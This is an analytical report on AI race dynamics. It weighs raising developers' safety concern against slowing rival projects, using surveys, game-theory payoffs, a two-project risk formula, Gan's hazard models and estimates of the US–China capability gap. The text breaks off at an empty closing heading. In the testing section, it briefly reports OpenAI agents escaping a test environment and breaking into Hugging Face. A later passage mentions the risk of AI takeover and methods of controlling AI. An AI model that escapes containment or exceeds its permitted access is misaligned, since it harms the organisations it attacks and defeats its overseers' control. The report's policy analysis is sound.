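# Raising AI developers' safety concern or slowing rival projects: how to compare the two

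## What are the two kinds of intervention?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China, are trying to build AI systems much more capable than the ones they sell today. Many of the people building them think this could end in catastrophe. Attackers might use such systems to cripple infrastructure or design weapons, or the systems might pursue aims their makers never intended and could no longer correct. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, reports that the median machine-learning researcher in a survey put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10%. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a leading scientist at Anthropic, put it above 10% within the next decade, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*.

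Anyone who wants to lower this risk can try to make developers and officials take safety more seriously, or try to slow a competing project that looks more dangerous. Money, time and goodwill used for one can't be used for the other, so it matters which does more good.

In this report, a *project* is any company, state programme or joint effort that is trying to build much more capable AI, and its *rivals* are the projects that compete with it. The word "rival" doesn't imply danger, since a rival may well be the more careful of the two.

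### Why projects race, and what speed costs

Companies hurry because being first often brings advantages. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists the usual ones: the first company can patent its innovations or keep them secret, make it hard for customers to switch, and secure scarce hardware, data and staff. By September 2026, the stock market had given companies another reason to hurry. *Η AI καλπάζει τρομακτικά γρήγορα*, a Greek article on Reporter.gr that draws on Reuters, describes the leading companies as racing for the best model, computing power and a stock-market listing all at once, with each new capability helping to justify the next round of funding.

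A careful developer tests its systems, studies their likely effects, researches how to make them reliable, and sometimes gives up a profitable product. A project's *safety effort* is the staff, computing power and time it actually spends on such work. Much of this effort could have gone into making the system more capable sooner.

Together, the two can start a spiral. One company cuts back on testing to move faster. This improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, so the others cut back too. The companies end up in roughly the same order as before but with riskier systems, and all of them would have preferred that nobody cut back. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had earlier formally modeled the same "race to the bottom".

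Askell and colleagues concede that the argument has a weakness. Companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that they often do better than the pioneer. If coming first is worth little, developers have little reason to cut corners for it. Drug makers also gain from speed, yet they do not race to the bottom on safety, most plausibly because regulators, courts and customers make failures expensive. Those pressures are weaker for AI because buyers cannot judge how safe a model is, developers measure safety poorly, and much of the harm would fall on people who are not customers. Even regulated companies sometimes compromise safety. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

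OpenAI's testing in the spring of 2025 illustrates the trade-off. The company tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Testers had only days for its newer model o3, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper's sources, of whom there were eight according to another summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), attributed this to competition from Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, The Decoder reports.

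The sources were anonymous, and the number of days is a crude measure of how much testing was done. Still, the short deadlines have some outside support. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, noted in February 2025 that it received an earlier version of GPT-4.5 one week before release. Access has since improved. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received both the final model and a version without its usual restrictions, along with the model's raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire, though OpenAI's lawyers and press office had to approve what METR published. More time to test the final model would not be enough either. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external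 testing* (2026) argues that tests on a final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Showing that a rival caused the hurry is harder still. In December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI's management declared a "code red", and 9to5Mac relayed reports that the next ChatGPT upgrade would come sooner as a result. An OpenAI executive told Fortune (2025) that the code red had helped but had not set the release date. The executive said the company had worked on the model for many months and selected customers had been trying it for several weeks.

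### Raising safety concern

*Safety concern* is the weight a decision-maker gives to the likelihood and severity of a catastrophe. Raising it means persuading people such as executives who set release dates, researchers who could work elsewhere, investors who could ask harder questions, and officials who write the rules. Grace lists ways to do this, including demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, opinion pieces, television appearances, science fiction, and helping people who are already worried to organise.

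Her argument for persuasion starts with a comparison to eating sand. Almost nobody does it, though no treaty forbids it, because people understand that it would do them no good. If building a certain kind of AI would probably kill everyone, including its builders, accurate information might be enough to stop most of them. Stigma may help where information is not enough, since people avoid what those around them condemn even when they do not share the reasons.

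How much raising concern helps depends on why a project is careless. Information can correct an executive who underestimates the danger. But an executive who judges the danger correctly may still press on, because the company collects the profits while strangers bear most of the risk, or because a rival will go ahead anyway. Information does much less to change these incentives. Liability law and regulation change them more directly, by making the company pay for harm it would otherwise ignore.

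Concern also doesn't always lead to effort. Grace observes that many people accept the argument about AI risk without changing what they do. Persuasion can even backfire, because an official who hears that AI may be dangerous also hears that it may be powerful, and may decide that the country needs to build more of it and build it faster.

### Slowing rivals

To slow a rival is to act on something it needs. In 2026 American politics offered examples of most of the methods.

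The obvious way to slow a rival project is to restrict its access to chips. In April a House committee advanced one bill that would press allies to stop selling chip-making equipment to China and another that would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). It also advanced a bill against model theft in the same week that Michael Kratsios, a White House official, spoke of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" by China. *Distillation* means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one, so a company that blocks it denies its rivals a cheap way to catch up. Investors can also slow a project by withholding money, and a richer competitor can do so by hiring away scarce researchers.

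Governments can also withhold permission. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that in June the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, and that officials were to approve customers one by one. This delayed sales but may not have delayed the building of the next model, and any estimate of a restriction's effect has to separate the two. The most extreme option is sabotage by a state, which some strategists propose as a threat to deter reckless projects.

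Grace thinks people dismiss the idea of slowing AI because they first think of sabotage or an impossibly perfect world treaty. Most of the measures she lists are mundane, such as persuading researchers and funders not to speed up AI, publishing less, and agreeing in advance on when to pause an experiment. She adds that societies hold back valuable technologies all the time. Geneticists in the 1970s organised a moratorium on some of their own experiments, and hardly any country pursues human cloning. Homeland Security News Wire also cites the geneticists but doubts that their example applies to AI, since commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves the way scientific ones may.

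Slowing rivals can overlap with persuasion. Someone who convinces a senator to vote for chip controls has raised concern in Washington and slowed a project in China. Motives can also be mixed. OpenAI reportedly backs tighter limits on China's access to chips, and cheaper Chinese models threaten its business. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, said that many of the safety views are sincere but that the companies are also commercially vulnerable.

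### One rival, everyone or oneself

Much of the argument about "slowing AI" comes from people using the phrase to mean very different things. Grace distinguishes three meanings. AI progress in general could slow, for instance because funding dried up. People and money could move from riskier work to safer work without slowing overall progress. Or developers could halt one category of system until they were confident it was safe.

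Those answers describe what slows down, but who slows down matters as much when comparing interventions. *Selective slowing* delays one project or group of projects and leaves the others alone, as a ban on chip sales to China is meant to do. *General slowing* delays all the leading projects together, which the heads of four large AI companies appeared to endorse in September 2026. A rule that binds every developer in only one country is selective, because it gives foreign projects time to catch up.

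The side effects of a delay depend on which project it slows. Delaying only the front project shortens its *lead*, the distance between it and the next project, and so leaves more projects close to the front. If the delayed project is a careful one, the delay gives less careful projects an advantage. A month of delay is probably worth more when systems are close to dangerous than it is years earlier, because researchers can then study the systems that worry them. Some delays may later be reversed. If a government caps the size of training runs and then lifts the cap, developers with money in hand could scale up faster than if there had been no cap.

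Slowing oneself is a special case of selective slowing, and Anthropic's experience shows the difficulty. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's safety policy originally committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The version in force since 24 February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), replaced that pledge. According to Semafor, an executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy's reasoning, quoted by PC Gamer, is that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". That could be right, though a company that simply did not want to stop would say the same. The argument depends on how much the rest of the field gains when one developer pauses.

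### Who can do what

A philanthropist can pay for safety research, public campaigns and lobbying, but cannot block anyone's access to chips. Political spending also has side effects. Zachary Jones, a critic quoted in Transformer, says the Public First political groups turned part of the left against AI safety advocates by backing moderate Democrats against progressives who also wanted AI regulation.

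Employees can argue from inside, refuse certain work or leave. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, had overseen the safety reports for 12 of its model launches, according to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*. In an essay quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. OpenAI responded that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. A resignation can raise concern outside the company, but it also removes a worried person from inside it. Employees have almost no influence over a rival except through their choice of where to work.

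A company sets its own pace and safety effort. It can hinder rivals by publishing less, guarding its models against distillation, hiring the people they need and lobbying for export controls, but it cannot by itself impose binding limits on them.

Governments have the most options because they can license, fund, ban or secretly sabotage AI work. Their laws are weaker abroad, though, and Askell and colleagues warn that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so strict national rules may lead countries to compete by offering looser ones.

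Grace is impatient with talk of what "we" should do. The speaker usually means the United States or the AI safety community, and gives up when that group has no good option, even though someone else may have one. If the United States would accept limits but fears that China would not, China is in an excellent position to propose them, and people can tell its government so.

### What the comparison turns on

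Which project is likely to finish first determines whose carelessness matters most and affects how much either intervention can achieve directly. Persuading a developer to care more about safety does little directly if that developer never reaches the front, and neither does delaying a rival that was already years behind.

A million dollars, or a year of a skilled person's work, can either increase one project's safety effort by some amount or delay another project by some number of weeks. To compare the two, we need to know how much each lowers the chance of catastrophe and what harm it does along the way.

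Last comes the reaction of competitors, which can undo or multiply whatever the action achieved. Grace shows how much hangs on this with three small games. Two players each decide whether to build. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's 10. In the "arms race" nothing else happens; in the "suicide race" any building destroys everything; in the mixed game it does so half the time. The payoffs to one player are these:

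| Who builds | Arms race | Suicide race | 50% chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this player | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only the other | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both | −1 | −11 | −6 |

Building is always a competitor's best choice in the arms race and never its best choice in the suicide race. In the mixed game, the best choice is to do what the other competitor does. Both building and neither building are therefore *equilibria*, meaning sets of choices in which no competitor gains by changing only its own.

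If *p* is the chance of destruction, the same payoffs give a player 9 − 20*p* for building alone, against 0 for abstaining, and −1 − 10*p* for building when the other builds, against −10 for abstaining. A player should therefore always build when *p* is below 45% and never when it is above 90%. In between, the best choice depends on what the player expects the other to do. If both players raised their estimate of *p* from 30% to 50%, each would now prefer to abstain if the other did too, but neither would gain by abstaining alone.

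Grace says the numbers are made up. She also has a more elaborate model, a spreadsheet in which each side divides its effort between safety and capability, and its results are harder to guess. In one setting, unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The opponent puts no effort into safety and would handle success somewhat worse. Committing fully to safety cuts one's own chance of winning from 50% to zero. The best choice in the model is still to put everything into safety, though most people would say these conditions call for racing. This is because half of the safety work carries over to the opponent, and a fairly safe victory for the other side is worth more than an unsafe one for one's own. Other plausible settings lead to the opposite advice.

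## How can their effects be measured on one scale?

Persuading a developer to take more care makes its AI less dangerous, while delaying a rival makes that rival less likely to finish first. Both actions change the chance of a catastrophe, and the size of that change can serve as the common scale.

### Total risk with two projects

Take two projects, A and B. Suppose that one of them will succeed first and that only the first success matters. Let *p* be the chance that A is first. (In Grace's games the same letter stood for the chance of destruction.) If A is first, it causes a catastrophe with probability *a*. B is first with probability 1 − *p*, and then causes one with probability *b*. The total risk is

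*R* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

Formal race models have the same structure. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), each developer's performance relative to the others determines its chance of winning, and the developers' investment in safety lowers the risk of a disaster that hurts all of them.

Here Δ marks the size of a change, and only one thing is changed at a time. Lowering A's danger by Δ*a* reduces the total by *p*Δ*a*, and lowering B's by Δ*b* reduces it by (1 − *p*)Δ*b*. Slowing B raises *p* by Δ*p*, which adds Δ*p* × *a* to the first term and subtracts Δ*p* × *b* from the second, so the total falls by Δ*p*(*b* − *a*).

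Suppose *p* = 0.7, *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.4. Then *R* = 0.14 + 0.12 = 0.26, and the three actions compare as follows:

| Action | Risk saved | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Cut A's danger from 0.20 to 0.15 | *p*Δ*a* | 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 |
| Cut B's danger from 0.40 to 0.35 | (1 − *p*)Δ*b* | 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 |
| Slow B so that *p* rises from 0.7 to 0.8 | Δ*p*(*b* − *a*) | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.020 |

Making A safer helps most here, even though B is twice as dangerous, because A is more than twice as likely to finish first.

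Slowing B does more than making A safer when Δ*p*(*b* − *a*) is greater than *p*Δ*a*. In the example, slowing B would have to raise *p* by more than 0.175, to about 0.88. To do more than the same improvement in B's safety, it would only have to raise *p* by more than 0.075.

Slowing B doesn't change total risk if the two projects are equally dangerous, and it increases total risk if B is the safer one. With *b* = 0.1, for example, total risk rises from 0.17 to 0.18. Someone who thinks *b* is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.1 should use the average, 0.25. Slowing B then reduces total risk by 0.005, a quarter of the figure in the table. The reduction from making A safer doesn't depend on *b*, so a person can be confident that making A safer helps without knowing which project is more dangerous.

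The savings from two actions taken together can differ from the sum of their separate savings. Making A safer and slowing B together save 0.060, slightly more than the 0.055 you get by adding the figures in the table, because A's improvement then counts in more of the possible outcomes. Making B safer and slowing B together save 0.030 instead of 0.035, because slowing B makes its improvement less likely to matter.

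Δ*p* is hard to estimate because restrictions cause delays, which are measured in weeks or months, not probabilities. Suppose the gap between the two finishing dates follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 months. A 0.7 chance that A finishes first then corresponds to an expected lead for A of a little over six months, and raising that chance to 0.8 requires delaying B by nearly four months. With a standard deviation of 3 months, a delay of one month would be enough. Estimating the value of a month's delay to a rival therefore requires some idea of how close and how predictable the race is.

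### What the next dollar buys

Dividing each reduction in risk by its cost gives the risk reduced per dollar. Suppose, with invented figures, that improving A costs $10 million and slowing B costs $4 million. Improving A then reduces risk by 0.0035 per million dollars, and slowing B reduces it by 0.005. Slowing B is better value, although it reduces risk less in total. The same calculation works with years of skilled people's time in place of dollars.

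These ratios usually get worse as spending increases. *Ways to buy time*, a list of projects for safety advocates, estimates that one or two very good teams could organise all the worthwhile meetings between safety researchers and AI developers, while at least five teams could usefully work on demonstrating that AI systems pursue unintended aims.

Spending inside a company has the same problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Li Gan, 2026) assumes that a developer that raises the safety share of its computing power from 5 to 20% learns 1.5 times as fast about how to make AI safe. At 80%, it learns 2.5 times as fast as at 5%, so each percentage point added after 20% has half the effect of each one added before. Delaying a rival that is already behind also has a diminishing effect. In the example above, the first four months or so raise A's chance by 10 percentage points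 and the next four by about 8. But while B is still the favourite, each further month of delay adds more than the one before.

A donor should therefore look at what the *next* dollar will do, since the average over past dollars can mislead. Suppose a $10 million campaign to make A safer saved 0.035, but 0.030 of that came from the first $5 million. The average is 0.0035 per million dollars, but the second $5 million saved only 0.001 per million, and the next million will probably save even less. Slowing B, at 0.005 per million, now looks five times as effective as that second $5 million. Lobbying for a law has a less gradual effect, because a bill either passes or fails. The next dollar slightly raises the bill's chance of passing, and may raise it most when the vote is close.

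A subsidy's effect also depends on who receives it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* finds, under assumptions it describes as reasonable, that when developers disagree enough about how costly safety is, a subsidy raises overall safety more if it goes to the developer who thinks safety is expensive. The other developer might have paid for much of the work anyway.

### What the formula leaves out

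The formula has no term for time. If A, the more careful project, is well ahead, delaying B hardly changes when the first dangerous system arrives, but delaying A postpones it and gives safety researchers everywhere extra months. In the example, a delay that lowered A's chance from 0.7 to 0.6 would add 0.02 to total risk. It would still be worthwhile if the extra months allowed each project to cut its danger by more than 0.02.

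Projects that lose can also do harm. In Gan's model, a catastrophe can start at any company, whichever one is ahead. If A and B both eventually succeed and each can independently cause a catastrophe, the total risk is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). With the same numbers, that is 0.52, twice the earlier figure. Cutting A's danger by 0.05 lowers the total by 0.03, while the same cut to B's lowers it by 0.04, so it's now better to improve the slower, more dangerous project, which reverses the earlier ranking. Changing which project succeeds first doesn't lower the risk unless the winner can stop the loser or protect everyone from it. The value of slowing a rival therefore depends heavily on whether a winner could do that.

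Finally, *a* and *b* don't stay put, because competitors react.

### The case for buying time

If delay gives every safety researcher more time, a small delay may be worth more than one person's whole career in research. For this reason, Akash (2022) proposed in *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* that about half of the people working on AI safety should try to buy time. A commenter called Emrik expressed the argument as a calculation.

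Suppose *W* people do safety work, each producing one unit a month, and *T* months remain before AI becomes dangerously capable. One researcher who keeps doing safety work will produce *T* units. Someone who instead delays dangerous AI by *D* months gives all *W* people *D* more months to work, which adds *DW* units. Buying time is better when *DW* > *T*, or *D* > *T*/*W*. With 300 researchers, the number people were using in that discussion, and four years to go, one person would need to delay dangerous AI by only about five days.

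Linch, another commenter, was doubtful. Perhaps 30,000 people were working to make AI more capable, a hundred times as many as worked on safety, so a person would have to be a hundred times better at buying time than at research. Emrik answered that the number of people on the other side cancels out of the comparison. Linch was right about slowing AI by talking individual developers out of their jobs. If all 30,000 contribute equally, stopping one of them for a year delays AI by about 18 minutes, while a safety researcher's year is worth about 29 hours of delay, so someone would have to remove a hundred developers to match one safety researcher. Emrik was right about a rule that slows everyone at once, though Linch added that such a rule is harder to win when more people's livelihoods depend on AI.

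The argument gives no special reason to prefer slowing rivals to raising concern. Most of the activities in *Ways to buy time* are forms of persuasion: talks with researchers at AI companies, demonstrations of alarming behaviour, and criticism of safety plans that won't work. The paper predicts that worried developers will slow down. One reader asked why it didn't just call this "persuading AI researchers". The arithmetic does favour any action that delays the *first* dangerous system, because *D* is close to zero for a project that is behind.

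*D* is easy to overestimate. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, called this "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Other research at the company continues in the meantime. For 300 safety researchers, two and a half days add up to about two person-years of work.

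Some measures would cause longer delays. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger new model in their own research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay an AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and one that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are not fully independent, since both use the forecasting model of Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project.

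*D* can also be negative. Max Clarke, commenting on Akash's post, argued that clumsy attempts to slow AI may alienate researchers and make later cooperation harder, whereas failed safety research usually changes nothing. Another commenter replied that safety research has also sped up AI, with OpenAI as the obvious example. Emrik later became much less optimistic about buying time but was still keen to look into it.

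### Does safety work continue during the delay?

The calculation treats every extra month as a normal working month for safety researchers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a second paper, shows how much this assumption matters. It treats safety knowledge as a stock that grows as long as people do research, and a larger stock makes every later model less dangerous. The paper distinguishes a pause in which all computing power serves customers from one in which the computing power freed from building stronger AI goes to safety research.

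Gan calculates that with *all* computing power on safety, it takes 2.9 months to learn enough to halve the danger of a given model. The other rows below follow from the same assumptions:

| What the company does | Months to halve the danger |
|---|---|
| Works at full speed, with 5% of computing power on safety | 8.0 |
| Pauses, and all computing power serves customers | 16.1 |
| Pauses, and the freed computing power goes to safety | 3.7 |
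| Puts all computing power into safety | 2.9 |

A company that redirects its computing power to safety during a pause learns more than four times as much per month as one that merely sells more of its product. All these figures depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan fitted an estimate to the AI Futures Project's judgments. If the research is half as productive as this estimate, every time in the table doubles.

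Even a well-used delay carries risk, because existing models can do damage during it. Gan calls this *state hazard* and separates it from *step hazard*, the danger of moving up to a stronger and unfamiliar model. A pause removes step hazard for as long as it lasts, but state hazard continues. Another month of delay is worthwhile if what researchers learn reduces the danger still ahead by more than current models add that month, so a delay in which they learn nothing only makes things worse. At the normal rate of learning, a month removes about 8% of the danger ahead.

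In Gan's main scenario, three companies race through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three took one month longer, the chance would fall to about 73%. If only one slowed down, the direct reduction would be about a third as large, before accounting for its competitors' reactions. The 75% is a starting assumption, the top of Gan's 25% to 75% range, so these figures illustrate the method and are not predictions.

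Delay can also do harm outside AI research. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) warns that risk from other dangerous technologies may build up in the meantime. It also mentions *hardware overhang*, a rebound driven by chips that accumulated during the delay. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers do, so a company that halves the share it spends on making AI more capable still finishes in only 22 months instead of 18.

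The extra chips could help safety too. After a year's wait, a developer could follow its original schedule with one eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the difference for safety. But a company trying to catch up might not choose to do that.

Restricting a rival's chips can hinder its safety researchers, who also need chips. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* finds that making inputs more expensive can improve safety when developers cut back on performance more than on safety. If they cut safety first, *b* rises while the restriction is in force, which could cancel the benefit of the delay.

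### Is a late month worth more than an early one?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the time to slow down is now and that slowing down made little sense in 2023. Models then could not plan, deceive or attack computer systems well enough for anyone to study how they might go wrong. He compares trying to make them safe to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two with current models could greatly reduce the risk.

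What researchers learn protects against all later danger, so an early pause would be better than a late one if a month of research were equally productive at any time. But in Gan's model, three quarters of the danger falls in the last 3 of the 18 months, so a developer that waits until month 15 to pause gives up protection against only the first quarter. If models were equally dangerous during either pause, the late one would be better as long as research had become more than about a third more productive by then. Stronger models are more dangerous to have around, so the gain has to be somewhat larger. Such a gain in productivity is modest if Amodei is even roughly right about how much researchers can learn from current models, but he doesn't estimate the difference.

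Waiting for the best moment to pause is itself risky. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a plan for making advanced AI safe, says that continuing to a late stage before pausing probably carries a substantial risk of AI takeover. It recommends accepting some of that risk to leave more time for making the eventual handover of work to AI safe, unless methods for controlling AI stop working before the late stage.

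Timing affects persuasion differently. In 2014, when experts put human-level AI decades away, an essay from the Global Priorities Project discussed which kinds of work are best done early. Research on a specific danger is worth less if done too soon, because people may pick the wrong problem or lack tools they will have later. Recruiting others and correcting a field's direction are worth more if started early, because the benefits accumulate. The essay's guess was that doing the work right away might make the research less than a tenth as valuable, and the recruiting and correcting ten times as valuable. It made an exception for research that has to proceed in stages, because adding people later can't make up for lost years.

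By the same reasoning, persuading a young researcher or a future regulator years in advance may produce several more advocates by the time it matters, while delaying a rival by a month produces none. As that time approaches, delay becomes more valuable by comparison, because new advocates have little time left to recruit others.

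## Which project is likely to succeed first?

The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close together at the front in late 2026, and the best Chinese developers are some months behind. The company Artificial Analysis combines many tests of AI models into one score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads this index with 65 points, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 47, and models from OpenAI, Google and Meta are in between.

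The order among the American companies keeps changing, so it is a poor guide to which of them will finish first. Anthropic leads now, but in December 2025 it was behind Google and OpenAI on another combined scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had 154 points, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had 152 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had 150. The margins of error that the research group Epoch AI gives for the three scores overlap. Epoch AI calculates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the four points between Google and Anthropic were worth about three and a half months of progress.

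Chinese models can also fall quickly in the rankings. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July 2026 to ninth by September, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI had all released newer models.

### How far behind are the Chinese projects?

From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, and the gap stayed between four and 14 months. Epoch AI measures the gap on a given day as the time since the best American model last scored no higher than the best Chinese model scores on that day. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. In mid-December 2025, for example, the best Chinese score was about 145. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level in April, so the gap was eight months.

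Most 2026 estimates of the gap are similar or a little shorter. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute found in July that the best Chinese models performed like American models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. A later Epoch AI estimate, cited by Tom's Hardware, puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Hardware also warns that the gap could grow to nine months as Chinese companies lose access to rented chips and American companies get better at blocking distillation.

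All these figures describe the past, and the time China will need to reach today's American level may be different. Epoch AI also tracks open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which include nearly all the leading Chinese models. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been on average four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed models. The closed models must have gained those 8 points unusually fast. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, a follower would need almost seven months to reach the closed models' current level.

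### Why the public gap can mislead

Anthropic and OpenAI also often keep their strongest models inside the company for months, while Chinese companies seem to release theirs quickly. An analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk therefore adds two months, a personal estimate, to the American lead, which would make it about nine months. According to NDTV, ten Chinese companies launched 16 models in September 2026 and five American ones launched at least 10 to 12, but these counts don't help to check the estimate because they don't measure how long a finished model waits before anyone outside the company can use it.

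The gap between Chinese and American models can look very different depending on the test. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, against 83.4 for Anthropic's model. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best Chinese score is 28% below the best American one. Neither percentage converts directly into months. Developers can also choose tests that suit them. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 19 on which it beat GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 on which it beat Claude Fable 5. Chris McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that a joint assessment by the American and British governments put the same model about six months behind in cyber capabilities.

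China has several competing AI projects. Epoch AI compares the best model from each country, whoever made it. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have taken turns near the top in China, so any one of them is usually further behind than the national figure suggests. A state programme that pooled their chips and researchers might do better than any of them, but Brookings describes China's national AI programmes so far as geared towards using AI in manufacturing, health care, research and public services. Some of the companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's chief executive decided after the launch of ChatGPT that human-level AI was a good bet, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*.

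### What computing power predicts

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has tried to explain the gap. According to ChinaTalk, it estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. Chinese companies then make up about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which leaves a gap of about 6.5 months, close to the one Epoch AI observes.

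Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of the ratio is worth about three and a quarter months, if all doublings are worth the same. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* adds that distillation helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips would. This is two doublings, or 6.5 months, so the figures agree. The same rule shows what happens if the ratio is not 16:

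| American advantage in computing power | Lead from computing power alone | Lead left after distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 9.8 months | 3.3 months |
| 10 times | 10.8 months | 4.3 months |
| 16 times | 13.0 months | 6.5 months |
| 32 times | 16.3 months | 9.8 months |

The ratio is uncertain. ChinaTalk applies it to leading companies, while 80,000 Hours applies it to the two countries. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses a tenfold gap and notes that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined.

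The estimate also assumes that the two sides are otherwise equally good at turning chips into capable models. Chinese companies have made important advances in efficiency because they are short of chips. But testing a new method takes a lot of computing power, and the richer companies can also hire more of the best researchers. Epoch AI therefore thinks the richer companies are more likely to innovate faster.

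ChinaTalk's numbers also don't quite fit together. If computing power alone gives American developers a 13-month lead, and the true gap, including unreleased models, is nine months, then copying can have shortened the lead by only four months, not 6.5. Either the American advantage is more than 13 months, copying helps less than the Institute for Progress estimates, or unreleased models add less than two months to the visible lead.

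### How much do followers gain?

*Fast-following* means advancing cheaply by copying or learning from the project in front. Distillation is one way to do this. A company that stays a few months behind can also use methods that others have paid to test, buy training data and practice tasks after prices fall, hire people who know what worked, or steal a model. ChinaTalk suspects that fast-following as a whole is worth slightly more than 6.5 months.

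The direct evidence on distillation comes from small experiments. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its own strongest model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Epoch AI found in similar experiments that distillation reduced the computing power needed by a factor of several on a test of advanced science questions and by a factor of hundreds or more on a mathematics test. It guesses that the saving across a wide range of abilities is several-fold but less than ten-fold. By the rule above, a threefold saving is worth about five months and a sixfold saving about eight.

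Chinese companies distil on a large scale. Anthropic says that five of them collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. This shows how much they want the data but not how much it helps. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert judges that an earlier set of such campaigns had a very mixed impact, and says that most distillation is rather benign work such as cleaning up existing data. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) says that Chinese progress would not stop or slow substantially without access to American models. But Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double, which is close to the Institute for Progress figure.

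This disagreement is partly about wording. Distillation could halve the gap and still not be the main source of Chinese progress, because most of what a Chinese model can do comes from its developer's own training. Who finishes first depends on the size of the gap, and the sceptics have offered no estimate of their own for that.

### Do leads last?

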